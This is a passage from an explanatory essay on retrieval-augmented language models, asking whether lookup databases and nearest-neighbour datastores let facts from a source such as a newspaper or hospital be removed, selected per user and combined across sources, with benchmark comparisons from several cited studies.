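|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Lookup model, same size | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Lookup model, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The small model with the database nearly matched one 18 times its size. Zhao and colleagues infer from the large drop without the database that the facts are not in the weights. The comparison with the ordinary model gives weaker support for this. On biographies, the lookup model without its database scored almost as well as the ordinary model, which had trained on the same facts without any masking. Both scores may be close to what a model gets by writing plausible generalities, in which case the test can't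 measure how much either had memorised. On T-REx, the lookup model lost more, but still completed over a third of the statements. Some of these are easy to guess, and testing a model trained without the facts would show how many. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

They also tested removal on a benchmark of 200 fictional authors, whose details no model could have learned elsewhere. After they deleted the facts for 5% of the data, a statistical test found no significant difference between the model and a reference model never trained on that data, and performance on other questions didn't fall. This is a good result, although failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that none exists. Newspaper articles would be harder, because they state the same fact in many ways. If the marking program misses one version, the model trains on it as ordinary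 text.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of such leftovers. The audit deletes facts from the database, then measures separately what the model still produces from its weights and what it still retrieves. The retrieval measurement matters because the lookup accepts approximate matches, so a query for a deleted fact may return a similar record.

Short facts about named entities make up only part of what a newspaper prints. *Co-LMLM* (2026) presents a successor that doesn't need facts in this form. Its model searches an index of unstructured text with a vector from its own activations, and is trained to copy what it finds instead of memorising it. KARLA is for organisations that already have a database, such as hospitals. It generates training examples from the database to teach a model to use it. This is convenient, but the model is then trained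 on text derived from the hospital's records, so deleting the records later would no longer guarantee that their contents are gone from the weights.

### Retrieval and the four conditions

Deleting a source's records removes them exactly from the datastore, but the whole system meets the removal condition only if its weights, search index and settings don't depend on that source. SILO comes close to this, but RETRO doesn't. Zhao and colleagues' model doesn't either, because its weights were trained on everything in the articles except the masked values.

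Retrieval easily meets the condition of independent training, because adding a source requires no training. The owner runs a public model over its text to produce the records, whereas each FlexOlmo owner had to train an expert. If the company later replaces its model, it has to recompute the keys of a nearest-neighbour datastore, because they are the old model's activations. RETRO's keys come from BERT, so they would remain usable.

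Using only some of the sources is just as simple. If every record has a source label, the search can skip the newspaper's records for one user and include them for the next. A single datastore with 20 sources can therefore serve any of the roughly one million possible combinations of sources, and owners can also withhold individual articles. When two sources report the same election result, the datastore holds a separate record from each, so the result is still available if either source is removed.

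The fourth condition, joint value, requires the network to combine records from different sources. When a doctor asks which patients are at risk, a RETRO-style model could retrieve both the newspaper's report and the hospital's device records. Cross-attention would then add information from both to the same running vector, and later layers would process the sum, so the sources would mix again, this time in the activations. The attention weights aⱼ add up to 1 across all the retrieved tokens, so adding a newspaper passage also reduces the weight on the hospital's records.

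This mixing lasts only for one answer. The company can measure the newspaper's exact effect on that answer by running the question again without the newspaper's records, whereas the same test on an ordinary model would require retraining. With nearest neighbours, the company can also see each source's share directly, because the final probability is a sum. In the pacemaker example, the newspaper's two records supplied 0.21 of the 0.23.

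### What a datastore handles poorly

A system may retrieve the right records and still fail to combine them. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added nearest-neighbour datastores to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The two facts were in different Wikipedia paragraphs, and the search returned only actors from *Stargate SG-1* because those records matched part of the question.

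On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, a datastore containing Wikipedia text slightly lowered all three models' scores. Even when Geng and colleagues ensured that the right answer was always among the retrieved records, Llama 3's score rose only from 25.1 to 49.9, because wrong answers also received votes. The question about at-risk patients has the same structure, so nearest-neighbour retrieval is a poor way to obtain joint value. A model that reads the retrieved passages is more likely to work, and Zhao and colleagues recommend that approach over their own for questions that take several steps.

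Datastores also help models more with facts than with skills. Geng and colleagues built a datastore from 3,940 mathematics textbooks. It made Llama 2 better at predicting the text of similar textbooks, lowering perplexity from 7.90 to 7.23, but the model's accuracy on school word problems fell from 14.8% to 13.5%.

No single hospital record states how to diagnose a disease, but a datastore can supply a little of this skill by combining many similar cases. Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved 1,024 records for each prediction, and combining them gives a kind of local average. This may be why SILO's accuracy on ten text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, rose from 57.0% to 71.1% with a datastore. But the average is useful only when the stored cases resemble the new one. For a patient with an unfamiliar combination of symptoms, the model needs a general rule,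 which it would have to learn by training on the records. The company could put such skills in a separately trained part and leave the facts in a datastore, a combination that Min and colleagues suggest studying.

### Does a datastore count as a representation?

On one view, retrieval does not split a network's knowledge by source, but avoids the need to split it. A representation consists of activations, and a file of newspaper articles is only data. The network learns nothing from the articles until it reads them, and it keeps nothing afterwards. SILO's weights, for example, contain no knowledge from the restricted text, so there is none to divide. The learned memory blocks of Pouransari and colleagues are closer to a split network, because training produces their contents.

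The boundary between datastore and network is partly an engineering choice. The keys of a nearest-neighbour datastore are saved activation vectors from the network itself. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that an ordinary model's last step also compares the current vector with a list of stored vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The same general formula describes both, so the datastore resembles a very large output layer with one entry for every occurrence of a token.

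Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, went further and replaced the datastore with a small network trained to map keys to values. This cut storage by a factor of more than 25, but it would also stop the sources from being kept separate, because all their records would train the same weights.

The second answer is convincing for nearest-neighbour datastores but less so for RETRO, whose database holds plain text that becomes a representation only when the encoder processes it. The distinction hardly matters to a newspaper that wants to withdraw its archive, because the four conditions concern how the system behaves and what it depends on. It matters more for OpenMined's hypotheses about neural networks, because a datastore can show that a network works well with facts it never learned, but not that the network could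 have learned them in separable parts.
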